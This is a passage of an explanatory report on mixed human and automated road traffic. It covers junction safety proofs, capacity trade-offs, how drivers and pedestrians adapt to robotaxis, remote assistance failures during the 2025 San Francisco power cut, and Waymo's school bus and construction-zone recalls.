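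The proof for junctions by Liu, Hsieh and Kumar takes better account of reaction time. Automated cars ask for permission by radio, while people follow lights with their usual meanings. Whenever one route has green or amber, all routes that cross it have red. Roadside sensors track the human-driven cars, and the light stays amber until no approaching driver is too close to stop. The system calculates the distance a driver needs as

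*v*² ÷ (2 × human braking) + speed limit × reaction time + a safety margin

A car travelling at 15 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a driver reaction time of 1.5 seconds, needs 45 metres to stop, or 47 metres with a 2-metre margin. If the driver is 50 metres away when the light turns amber, the system treats the driver as able to stop and may change the light to red. A driver who is looking at a phone and takes 2.5 seconds to react needs 60 metres, so the car enters the junction on red. The proof does not cover that driver, or anyone who deliberately runs the light.

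A designer could instead assume a reaction time of 4 seconds. The proof would then cover more people, but the amber light would last longer and everyone else would have to wait. Choosing the reaction time therefore means deciding how many inattentive drivers to protect against. The right value can't be derived mathematically and has to come from measurements of real drivers.

Hayat and colleagues had a similar guarantee for their car on Interstate 24. Its software calculated the highest speed from which it could stop safely even if the car ahead braked as hard as possible. The guarantee held only if the car started with enough room and nobody cut in too closely. It also covered only collisions with the vehicle ahead, which driverless taxis already seem to avoid well.

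### What these designs give up in efficiency

A provably safe mixed road may carry less traffic than one with only human drivers because, according to Liu, Ma and Kumar, people "dangerously trade off safety for throughput" by following too closely. If every car at 30 metres per second kept the 40-metre gap from the example, a lane would carry about 2,400 cars an hour, compared with about 3,090 at the one-second gap that the Munich researchers gave their simulated drivers. Liu and colleagues propose running automated cars in close groups to recover the lost capacity, but few such groups would form when automated cars are a small share of traffic.

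Even full automation may raise road capacity only slightly if the cars do not rely on very short gaps. Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated automated car on real motorway data to balance safety, comfort, speed and fuel use. Replacing all human drivers with it raised capacity by about 7.5%, whereas capacity doubles in the example of linked cars. Kumar and colleagues note that earlier studies predicted large gains because they assumed instant reactions and very short gaps. The simulated car improved fuel efficiency by about 29% above 50 kilometres an hour, but by less than 2% below that speed.

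Cars designed to smooth traffic can also slow it down. The controller that Jang and colleagues trained for slow traffic raised fuel economy by up to 23% in simulated stop-and-go waves, but it cut average speed by 27.5% when the road was clear. The team solved this by switching to a second controller above 60 miles an hour. That controller had little effect on a clear road, where it raised speed by 1.6%.

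Most of the loss from careful following is temporary in principle, because a car that checks for a link can close the gap once the cars around it are linked too. But when only 20% of cars are linked, the owner of such a car would have paid for a radio that did very little. At that stage, a manufacturer could offer the benefit of close following only by having its cars follow human drivers more closely than is safe.

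## How do people change their behaviour around automated vehicles?

Human drivers may start following other cars more closely when the automated vehicles around them do. People may also take advantage of cars that always give way, or lose the habit of taking turns with one another. The crash simulations leave out these changes because they fix human behaviour in advance.

### Copying short gaps

Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014), in *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, asked 30 people in a driving simulator to follow a vehicle along a motorway on three drives. Groups of automated vehicles travelled beside them with time gaps of 0.3 seconds on one drive and 1.4 seconds on another, and the third drive had no groups. Participants kept shorter gaps beside the 0.3-second groups than beside the 1.4-second groups, both on average and at their closest. They also spent more time within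 1 second of the vehicle ahead, which the team treated as unsafe.

Drivers who choose short gaps do not seem to make up for them by reacting faster. In a simulator experiment whose abstract Driver Safety Blog reproduces, habitual close followers were not confirmed to react faster in general, though they did seem to when unsure how hard the vehicle ahead would brake. Gouy's participants followed closely because of the traffic beside them, so they had even less reason to be unusually quick.

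The effect did not carry over from one drive to the next. That is reassuring about a single trip, but it is little evidence of how commuting beside such vehicles every day for years would affect someone.

In *Social contagion when driving among automated vehicles* (De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, 2022), participants drove in simulated traffic that was 0%, 50% or 100% automated. The automated vehicles kept gaps of 0.5 seconds and the simulated human drivers kept gaps of 1.1 seconds. Participants followed more closely as the share of automated vehicles rose. When they were next to automated vehicles at a traffic light, they also set off sooner after it turned green and reached full acceleration sooner. Perhaps they responded faster only because the neighbouring cars had already moved, and this kind of faster response would not help anyone brake.

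Participants also drove at a steadier speed in fully automated traffic, and the difference between their speed and that of the vehicle ahead shrank as the share of automated vehicles rose. A shorter gap reduces the time to collision but a smaller speed difference increases it, so the net effect on safety is unclear. De Zwart and colleagues recruited only 32 people, and 15 of them felt too sick in the simulator to finish. The team had hoped to build the results into the Levitate project's traffic simulations, but the pandemic delayed the work.

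In the encounter model, copying would raise *h*, the risk when two human drivers meet. With *m* = 0.6, an automated share of 20% lowers total risk by 16%. If copying raised *h* by a fifth, total risk would fall by only about 4%, even though the automated cars were as safe as before.

### The pedestrian game of chicken

A pedestrian who is certain a car will stop has no reason to wait for it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the argument. A delay lowers either side's payoff by 1, and a collision lowers the pedestrian's by 1,000 and the driver's by 100. The pedestrian's payoff comes first.

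| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

If the car keeps going with probability *q*, the pedestrian's expected loss is 1,000*q* from crossing and 1 from waiting, so crossing is worthwhile only if *q* is below one in a thousand. With human drivers, even a small chance that the driver is drunk or looking at a phone is enough to make people wait. If an automated car always yields, *q* is zero, so the pedestrian should always cross and the car is delayed every time.

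Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians will be able to behave "with impunity" around automated vehicles. According to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked, he thinks this could help cities move towards neighbourhoods built around walking, but the resulting delays could also put people off automated cars. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a blog post about the research, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

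If every car stops, the harm is delay. The danger comes from the human-driven cars still on the road. Suppose that *q* is 0.002 for human-driven cars and zero for automated ones, and that pedestrians cannot tell them apart. At an automated share of *p*, a pedestrian who steps out loses 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than the loss from waiting once *p* exceeds 50%. Above that share, a pedestrian who followed these payoffs would step out in front of every car, even though each human-driven car would be as dangerous as before.

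### What people do around cautious cars

Today's driverless taxis do not always yield to pedestrians. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes a test in which the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in one week. Waymo replied that its software predicts whether a pedestrian is going to cross. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks* adds that Fowler took one step off the kerb and then paused, while Waymo's software relies on signs of intent such as forward motion. Waymo's cars may also keep going if traffic in the next lane does.

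Fowler's test is evidence against the assumption that automated cars always yield, but it involved one pedestrian, who hesitated. The cars might well respond differently to someone who strides into the road. If so, pedestrians could learn that they can make a Waymo stop by continuing to walk.

Companies can also make their cars harder to take advantage of. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo says it aims for assertiveness so that its cars blend in and are more predictable. In the game, an assertive car makes *q* look larger than zero, which works only if pedestrians believe the car might not stop.

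Waymo's crash record shows few pedestrian injuries so far. But injury counts do not measure how often people wait, which the game predicts will change. A direct test would compare how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars at the same crossings, and repeat the comparison as people got used to the driverless cars.

Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that the habit will spread from pedestrians to cyclists, who will stop checking before they merge, and to delivery drivers, who will double-park in front of robotaxis. Du, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Cooperative Control Framework for CAV Lane Change*, worry that motorists will text or follow too closely because they count on automated cars to tolerate it. Neither source offers behavioural data, but a road test in the Netherlands gives some support to the idea that drivers take more liberties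 with automated cars.

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), 18 men drove their own cars on a quiet road alongside a test car. On some runs the test car had a fake sensor on its roof and a sticker reading "Self-driving". The same professional driver drove it the same way on every run, but on the "self-driving" runs he held the wheel low to hide his hands.

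Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of an approaching test car when it appeared to be automated. They showed which gaps they would accept by lowering a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out. They also moved back in more closely in front of the car after overtaking it when it appeared to be automated. Overall, they did not follow it more closely. About half kept a longer gap than they did behind the human-driven car, and half kept a shorter one.

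The team then told some participants that the automated car drove very safely and could predict what others would do. The smallest gap they would accept fell on average from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, or by about 14 metres at the test car's speed of 40 kilometres an hour. The gap did not change significantly for participants who read that the car could not always detect its surroundings. Since the car drove the same way throughout, the label and the reassurance must have caused most of the difference. The hand signal carried no risk, though, so people might leave more room if they actually had to pull out.

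### How automatic steering ended turn-taking

When two drivers meet on a narrow road, one has to pull aside. If they meet often, they can take turns, which is fairer and saves time overall. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested what happens to turn-taking when cars help avoid a collision.

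The researchers recruited 300 people online and paired them up. Each person drove a small robot car over the internet, watching the road through an onboard camera. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road and had to pass each other. A car that left the road lost 75% of its speed. Each pair played ten rounds. Players earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly, and nothing for a crash.

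Let *b* be the benefit of a clear run, *c* the cost of swerving by hand, and *c*\* the cost when the car swerves automatically. A player's payoffs are then:

| | The other goes straight | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0, or *b* − *c*\* with automatic steering | *b* |
| You swerve | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

Suppose *b* is 3 and *c* is 2. Two players who take turns going straight each earn 3 in one round and 1 in the next, an average of 2. If both always swerve, they average 1. Without automatic steering, a player who expects the other to go straight should swerve, because 1 is better than 0.

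Automatic steering removes the zero payoff. If *c*\* is no larger than *c*, going straight is at least as good as swerving, whatever the other player does. Neither player then has a selfish reason to give way, so both drive straight at each other and let the cars swerve at the last moment.

Some pairs had only a warning to help them drive. Others had automatic braking, automatic steering, or both. Automatic braking stopped the car once near an obstacle, and the player then decided what to do next. Half the pairs in each group could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the percentage of rounds in which players took turns.

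| Driving aid | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave players time to see what the other driver was doing. Without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which one player gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%. With automatic steering, that share fell to 4.7%. Players approached each other faster, and even when one of them swerved early, it was usually too late for the other to benefit. Players with automatic steering also sent a message only 15.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% for players with no aid, and their cars had often passed each other before a message could arrive.

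The changed payoffs do not fully explain the result. When cars had both aids, they braked and then swerved, which cost more than swerving by hand. Taking turns would again have paid best, yet players who could send messages did so in only 5.3% of rounds. Shirado and colleagues suggest that once the machine prevents the collision, people stop seeing a problem they have to solve together.

Automatic steering reduced crashes despite the loss of this give-and-take, and its users earned more than players in any other group, including those who managed to take turns. Taking turns earns *b* − *c*/2 on average, so two players who both go straight earn more whenever the cost of the automatic swerve, *c*\*, is less than half of *c*.

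The risk comes when people who are used to the aid have to manage without it. In a further test, 15 pairs played five rounds with automatic steering and five without. After the researchers switched it off, players gave way no more often than the researchers would have expected with it on. Their driving and messaging didn't change noticeably either. But pairs who gained automatic steering halfway adapted to it quickly. Five rounds are too few to tell how long the old habit would have lasted.

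The experiment also always gave both players in a pair the same equipment, and both knew it, so it did not test the most relevant case for mixed traffic. On a real road, a driver with automatic steering would meet drivers without it, who could still crash if they relied on the other car to move.

In a later experiment, reported in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 240 people play the same game with either robot cars or virtual ones. With automatic steering, no pair took turns in any version, and players swerved before the warning only 6.6% of the time, compared with 37.9% when they had to steer for themselves.

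Handing decisions to a machine does not always make people more selfish. Verdict reports a US study in which 1,225 volunteers played games about cooperation between cars. They were more likely to cooperate when they programmed an automated car in advance than when they drove themselves, apparently because the immediate reward for selfishness was less obvious. Shirado's players, by contrast, were still driving and could see the road ahead clear as they sped up. A passenger who decides before a trip how courteous the car should be might behave more like the volunteers in the US study.

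### Calmer driving behind automated cars

Automated cars can also improve the driving of people behind them. Soni and colleagues review three field tests of people following an automated car, each with nine or ten drivers. In the two US tests, drivers varied their speed less behind the automated car than behind a human-driven one, though they also followed a little more closely. In the third test, in China, drivers who believed in the technology followed more closely, those who doubted it kept a greater distance, and those with no strong view drove as usual.

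As with the controlled cars on the ring road and Interstate 24, this benefit could begin with the first automated cars.

Ferrarotti, Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout*, trained simulated automated cars to cut delay and pollution at a roundabout in Milan, then asked people to drive through it in a simulator. Participants judged the traffic safer and smoother when 80% of it was automated than when 20% was. In the traffic simulation, the human-driven cars also crossed up to 8.5% faster. But drivers who feel safer are not necessarily safer, and they may leave smaller gaps, as Soni's participants did after reading that the automated car was reliable.

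### Marking automated cars and signalling what they will do

If a car is labelled as automated, honest road users know that nobody inside will return a wave or make eye contact, but people who want to push in also know that the car is likely to give way. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that playing chicken with a car depends on knowing this. While automated cars are rare and hard to recognise, people may wait because they cannot tell whether a human is driving.

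The argument for leaving cars unmarked weakens as more cars become automated. In the pedestrian example, people who cannot tell the cars apart wait for every car when fewer than half are automated, and step out in front of every car when more than half are. With reliable labels, they would step out in front of automated cars whatever the share, but still wait for human drivers. Labels would therefore delay automated cars from the start, but once most cars were automated, they could save the lives of pedestrians who would otherwise assume that every car would stop. The label would have to switch off whenever a person took over the driving, or it would lead people to step out in front of a human driver.

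Drivers adapt to automated cars even when they cannot recognise them. In *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, Reddy (2025) used a simulator to study drivers joining a main road from a side road. When drivers could not recognise the automated cars, they tended to imitate them, accepting smaller gaps if those cars drove assertively and larger gaps if they drove defensively. When drivers could recognise the automated cars, they pulled out closer in front of defensive ones and left more room in front of assertive ones.

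So other drivers can pick up an unmarked automated car's driving style, but may react to that style instead if the car is marked. Manufacturers could make marked cars drive more assertively to discourage people from cutting in, but this would leave less room for other people's mistakes. Reddy found that drivers' response to a recognisable automated car depended on how much they trusted automation, and this trust could change as the cars become familiar. However, Soni and colleagues cite a simulator study by Fuest and others in which marking the car made no difference to how people drove.

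A signal of intent gives more limited information. According to Waymo (2024), icons on the roof dome of its cars show pedestrians that the car is yielding to them. This helps cautious people who would otherwise wait at the kerb, unsure whether the car had seen them. The signal is less useful for deciding in advance which cars to exploit, because it appears only once the car is giving way, but it does confirm to anyone who steps out to test the car that it is yielding. It also applies to only one car, so a pedestrian who trusts it may walk into the path of a human driver in the next lane.

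### The missing record of long-term change

No large dataset tracks individual drivers while the automated share of traffic around them rises. Soni's participants made ten runs past one test car and Shirado's pairs played ten rounds, so neither experiment can show whether people become bolder or lose interest after many more encounters. Reddy lists long-term adaptation as a question for further study because it could differ greatly from people's initial behaviour. *Sharing the Road* (He, Sun and Yu, 2025) also describes data on automated vehicles as sparse.

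Researchers cannot yet rely on simulations to predict how people will change their behaviour around automated vehicles. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular traffic simulators control the surrounding vehicles with simple rules or replay recorded journeys, and do poorly at reproducing how real drivers vary and adapt. A replayed driver cannot respond to a car that was not in the recording. Researchers can train more realistic driver models on recorded traffic, but those models learn how people drive now, when automated cars are rare.

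Leaving changes in driver behaviour out of a simulation can make a large difference to its results. When Reddy added the measured changes in gap acceptance to a simulated T-junction, estimated delays on the side road rose by up to 75% with 75% of vehicles automated. Reddy leaves the effect on crashes for later research.

To measure adaptation properly, researchers could fit recorders to the cars of several thousand people and track their following distances and near-misses for years. Some of the drivers would live in cities where driverless services are growing and others in similar cities without them, which would help separate adaptation from other changes, such as new speed limits or safer cars. The recording would have to begin before driverless cars became common, because researchers could not later measure how the same people drove without them.

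## What goes wrong where machines still depend on people and on streets built for them?

When an automated car meets something it cannot handle, it usually relies on a person, either the driver in a Level 3 car or a remote assistant for a driverless taxi. It also has to read signals meant for human eyes from traffic lights, school buses and police officers. In theory, a car in the end state would need neither the person nor these signals. During the mixed period, the person may be out of practice or busy with hundreds of other cars, and the software may misread the signals.

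### Why automation leaves people the hardest moments

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the first problem long before driverless taxis existed, mainly in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

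Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

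The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. According to Bainbridge, people who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A Level 3 driver who has been reading has no such preparation. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 300 metres in 10 seconds. In that time the driver has to look up, find the nearby vehicles, work out why the car has requested a takeover and decide what to do, which together take longer than putting both hands back on the wheel.

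Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The driver of a car with Level 2 automation has much the same job, and the better the system drives, the less there is to notice.

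Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of plant operators would lack the experience of the first, who had learned their skills by running plants manually before automation. How far this applies to cars depends on how much driving people still do. Someone who uses a Level 3 system only in motorway jams gets plenty of practice on the rest of the trip, but someone whose car drives itself for all but a few minutes a week gets very little. A teenager who learns in such a car may never develop the skill at all.

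The paper is a short argument based on studies of plant operators and laboratory tests of attention, so it cannot be used to estimate how many crashes takeovers cause, but it does indicate where to look for them. In the cruise control test by Gunter and colleagues, the seventh car in the line returned control to its driver while braking hardest.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast things go wrong and how much disruption stopping causes. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is quick enough. If there is slightly more time, people can manage with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. If shutting down is simple and causes little disruption, the machine should do it automatically. Level 4 cars follow this last rule when they pull over or wait for advice. One car stopping on a quiet street causes little disruption, but hundreds stopping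 at the same time, or one stopping in front of an ambulance, cause much more.

### When many drivers take over in the same place

Takeovers can also cluster. If a Level 3 system cannot handle road works, every car using it will hand control back to its driver on the approach to the same road works.

Suppose five automated cars drive 2 seconds apart at 25 metres per second, and each driver needs 10 seconds to adjust after taking over. If all five take over at the same sign, the fifth driver starts 8 seconds after the first. For the next 2 seconds, all five are adjusting at once, and the last four are each following a driver who is also adjusting. If each car instead returns control 200 metres further along the road than the car ahead of it, the takeovers happen 10 seconds apart, and only one driver is adjusting at any moment. The five takeovers are then spread over 800 metres of road.

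TransAID, a European research project, proposed roadside equipment that would signal to approaching automated cars when and where to return control to their drivers, so that takeovers were spread along the road. The cars would need a radio link, and somebody would have to know about an obstacle in advance, which is realistic for planned road works but much less so for a crash that happened a minute ago.

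A similar danger arises where a new protective system ends and an older one begins. In July 2013, a passenger train derailed on a curve near Santiago de Compostela in Spain, killing about 80 people. It was travelling at about 179 kilometres an hour, where the limit was 80. The driver had been on the phone with the train's conductor. Most of the new high-speed line had a European system that supervises a train's speed continuously, but its trackside equipment ended a few kilometres before the curve. After that, trains had only an older Spanish system, which did not enforce the lower limit there.

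The operator had also switched off the European system on that type of train because of reliability problems, so the driver had been responsible for the speed throughout the journey, and no machine handed over control at the boundary. But the designers had put the boundary just before the place where the driver had to brake most sharply, and the only protection there was the driver's attention. The railway later installed trackside beacons that make trains slow down before the curve, a cheap measure that the older system could already support.

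### Why remote assistance can fail all at once

Driverless taxis have nobody aboard to take over. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff give advice, which the car's software can accept or reject, but do not steer the car or watch it continuously. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay for messages between a car and a remote centre was 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

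Few outsiders know how heavily the cars rely on remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a survey of seven US companies, all of which refused to say how often their staff step in. Hubbard's state data give a partial answer for Waymo in California, with about 4 stops for remote assistance per 100 rides.

Even a low average rate of requests for help doesn't show whether a company has enough staff. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car requests help once every two hours, so the fleet makes 500 requests an hour. If each request takes a minute to answer, about 8 staff are busy on average. The company keeps 20 on duty to be safe. As long as the requests are independent, more than 20 cars will need help at once well under 0.1% of the time, so the service could run for months without a noticeable queue.

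Now suppose that a power cut darkens the traffic lights and each car needs to ask six questions an hour. That is 6,000 questions an hour, enough to keep 100 staff busy. The 20 on duty can answer only 1,200. Cars that are waiting for an answer don't ask new questions, so the queue stops growing at some point, but by then most of the fleet is standing still:

| | Normal day, 20 staff | Power cut, 20 staff | Power cut, 100 staff |
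|---|---|---|---|
| Cars driving | about 992 | 180 | 900 |
| Cars getting an answer | about 8 | 20 | 100 |
| Cars waiting in the queue | almost none | 800 | almost none |
| Wait for an answer | almost none | 40 minutes | almost none |

The staff's speed determines the middle column. They release 20 cars a minute, and each car drives for 9 minutes before it needs help again, so at most 180 can be driving at once. At that rate, each of the other 800 waits 40 minutes. The fleet would get close to this state within about half an hour.

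The company in this example had more than twice the staff it normally needed. It wrongly assumed that the cars' requests for help would be independent, when all the cars had the same software and relied on the same traffic lights. A thousand human drivers would also find the junctions difficult with the lights out, but each would decide separately what to do.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

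Waymo (2026) gives a timeline of the power outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Traffic lights were going dark from about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because its own buildings were losing power too. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

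Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a public hearing (SFCTA, 2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops.

After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the count overstates how often the software failed at a dark traffic light. But it is a poor measure of how badly the cars blocked the streets, because it counts a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one,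 and Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 separate reports about automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because cancelling rides did not clear cars that were already stuck. In seven of the 42 cases, a Waymo blocked a city transit vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. Staff were too busy that evening to record everything, so the true numbers are probably higher.

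Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that staff may have to free these cars in a particular order, which is hard to do if the remote assistance system treats every car separately. Helping the car at the back of the line achieves nothing while the cars ahead of it are still stuck. This problem will get worse as the share of automated cars rises, because more of the cars around a stalled robotaxi will also be robotaxis.

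Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems mostly right. When a car's software could not determine what to do, the car waited for a person, as its designers intended. The designers had not planned for so many cars to need help at once.

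The end state would not necessarily solve this, because a power cut could also shut down the computers that schedule cars through junctions without traffic lights. Automated cars would then have to negotiate every junction among themselves. They might do this well, but a designer would have to build and test that ability, as Waymo had to for dark traffic lights.

### Trouble for the emergency services

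The best documented harm from the power cut was delay to emergency crews. SFMTA describes three cases from the fire department's dispatch records.

The first fire engine reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other crews could get in. Later, a disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. for an address near 7th Street. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At about the same time, a Waymo blocked another crew on its way to a fire in Chinatown. The city had sent the company electronic messages at 5:32 and 5:37 to avoid the area, and a dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53.

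The hotline was also overloaded. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. They had had the same problem six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

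Three cases are few compared with the 801 calls the fire department received in those 24 hours, and the records do not show whether any patient was harmed. Human drivers block ambulances too, but they usually pull forward when a firefighter shouts at them. Moving a driverless car takes longer. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through a speaker on the car and, if remote staff cannot move it, ask them to release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. Each step takes a trained person away from the emergency, and the last two depend on someone at the company answering.

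Emergency crews have had similar trouble when the power was on. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, according to KQED. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of alleged incidents from government records, police reports, lawsuits and videos, including cars that obstructed emergency crews or drove into flooded streets. Waymo replied, correctly, that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and its much lower rate of injury crashes may well save more people than these delays harm. But crash rates don't include people whose ambulance came late, so nobody can yet make the comparison properly.

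### School buses and a fix that may not have worked

Drivers in the United States must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a small stop sign on its side, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly drove past school buses displaying these signals.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

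Both rules were sensible on their own, and the feature had caused no such trouble before August. An update to a third part of the software brought the rules into conflict. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and finished updating all affected cars by 17 November. On 10 December the company filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

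On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

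So the software had been right to stop, and the human check led it into a mistake. Bainbridge anticipated something close to this. If a company installs a computer because it decides better than a person, it is odd to let the person overrule it, especially one who has just been shown an unfamiliar street. Companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars would reject dangerous advice, but Markey's report cites this incident as a reason to doubt this. The report also criticises Waymo for using staff overseas, but that cannot explain this case, because the staff member was in Michigan.

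The Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed the bus while it was stopped. The other five were ordinary passenger vehicles driven by people, and one of them followed the Waymo past the bus. That driver might have done so anyway, but an automated car that breaks a rule may encourage the people behind it to do the same.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether Waymo's December recall had fixed the school bus violations. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

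This is worrying, but the repair may still have helped. Suppose the faulty software caused 10 incidents a month for two months, and the repaired software caused 2 a month for the next twelve. The repair would have cut the rate by 80%, yet 24 of the 44 incidents would have come after it. To judge the repair, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the public version of the filing hides the total count, and that Waymo reports no citations since March. Some later incidents may also have had causes that the repair was not meant to address, such as the wrong answer from Michigan.

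A school bus could one day broadcast a radio message when it extends its stop arm, so automated cars would not need to recognise flashing lights or ask a person. Every school bus would need a radio, but not every car would have to be automated. Cars would still need to watch for children who cross where there is no bus.

### Police signals and closed lanes

Some of the hardest signals to interpret are temporary. A police officer directing traffic can overrule a green light, and a row of cones can close a lane that the car's map shows as open. Human drivers learn these exceptions partly by watching what everyone else does.

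In November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them to. The other was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Eight such events occurred between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

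On one freeway, police were running a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars deliberately slow all the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Most human drivers would recognise that the police wanted everyone to stay back, but software that detects only slow vehicles and an open path might overtake. A day earlier, three Waymos had driven into an active construction zone.

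California then banned Waymo from its freeways, citing the danger to construction workers, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo had already suspended freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places in May after a similar incident. In June, it recalled 3,871 vehicles because, according to NHTSA (2026), they might enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. The problem's return suggests that it is harder to fix than a conflict between two rules. Each construction site is laid out differently, and crews place the cones with human drivers in mind.

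### What Waymo changed after the power cut

Waymo's filing describes two changes it made that affect the queue for remote assistance. An internal alert goes off when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a whole district as having lost power, so that cars there are prepared for dark lights and send fewer questions about them. The alert is the kind of tool Bainbridge recommended, because people are poor at noticing rare events by themselves.

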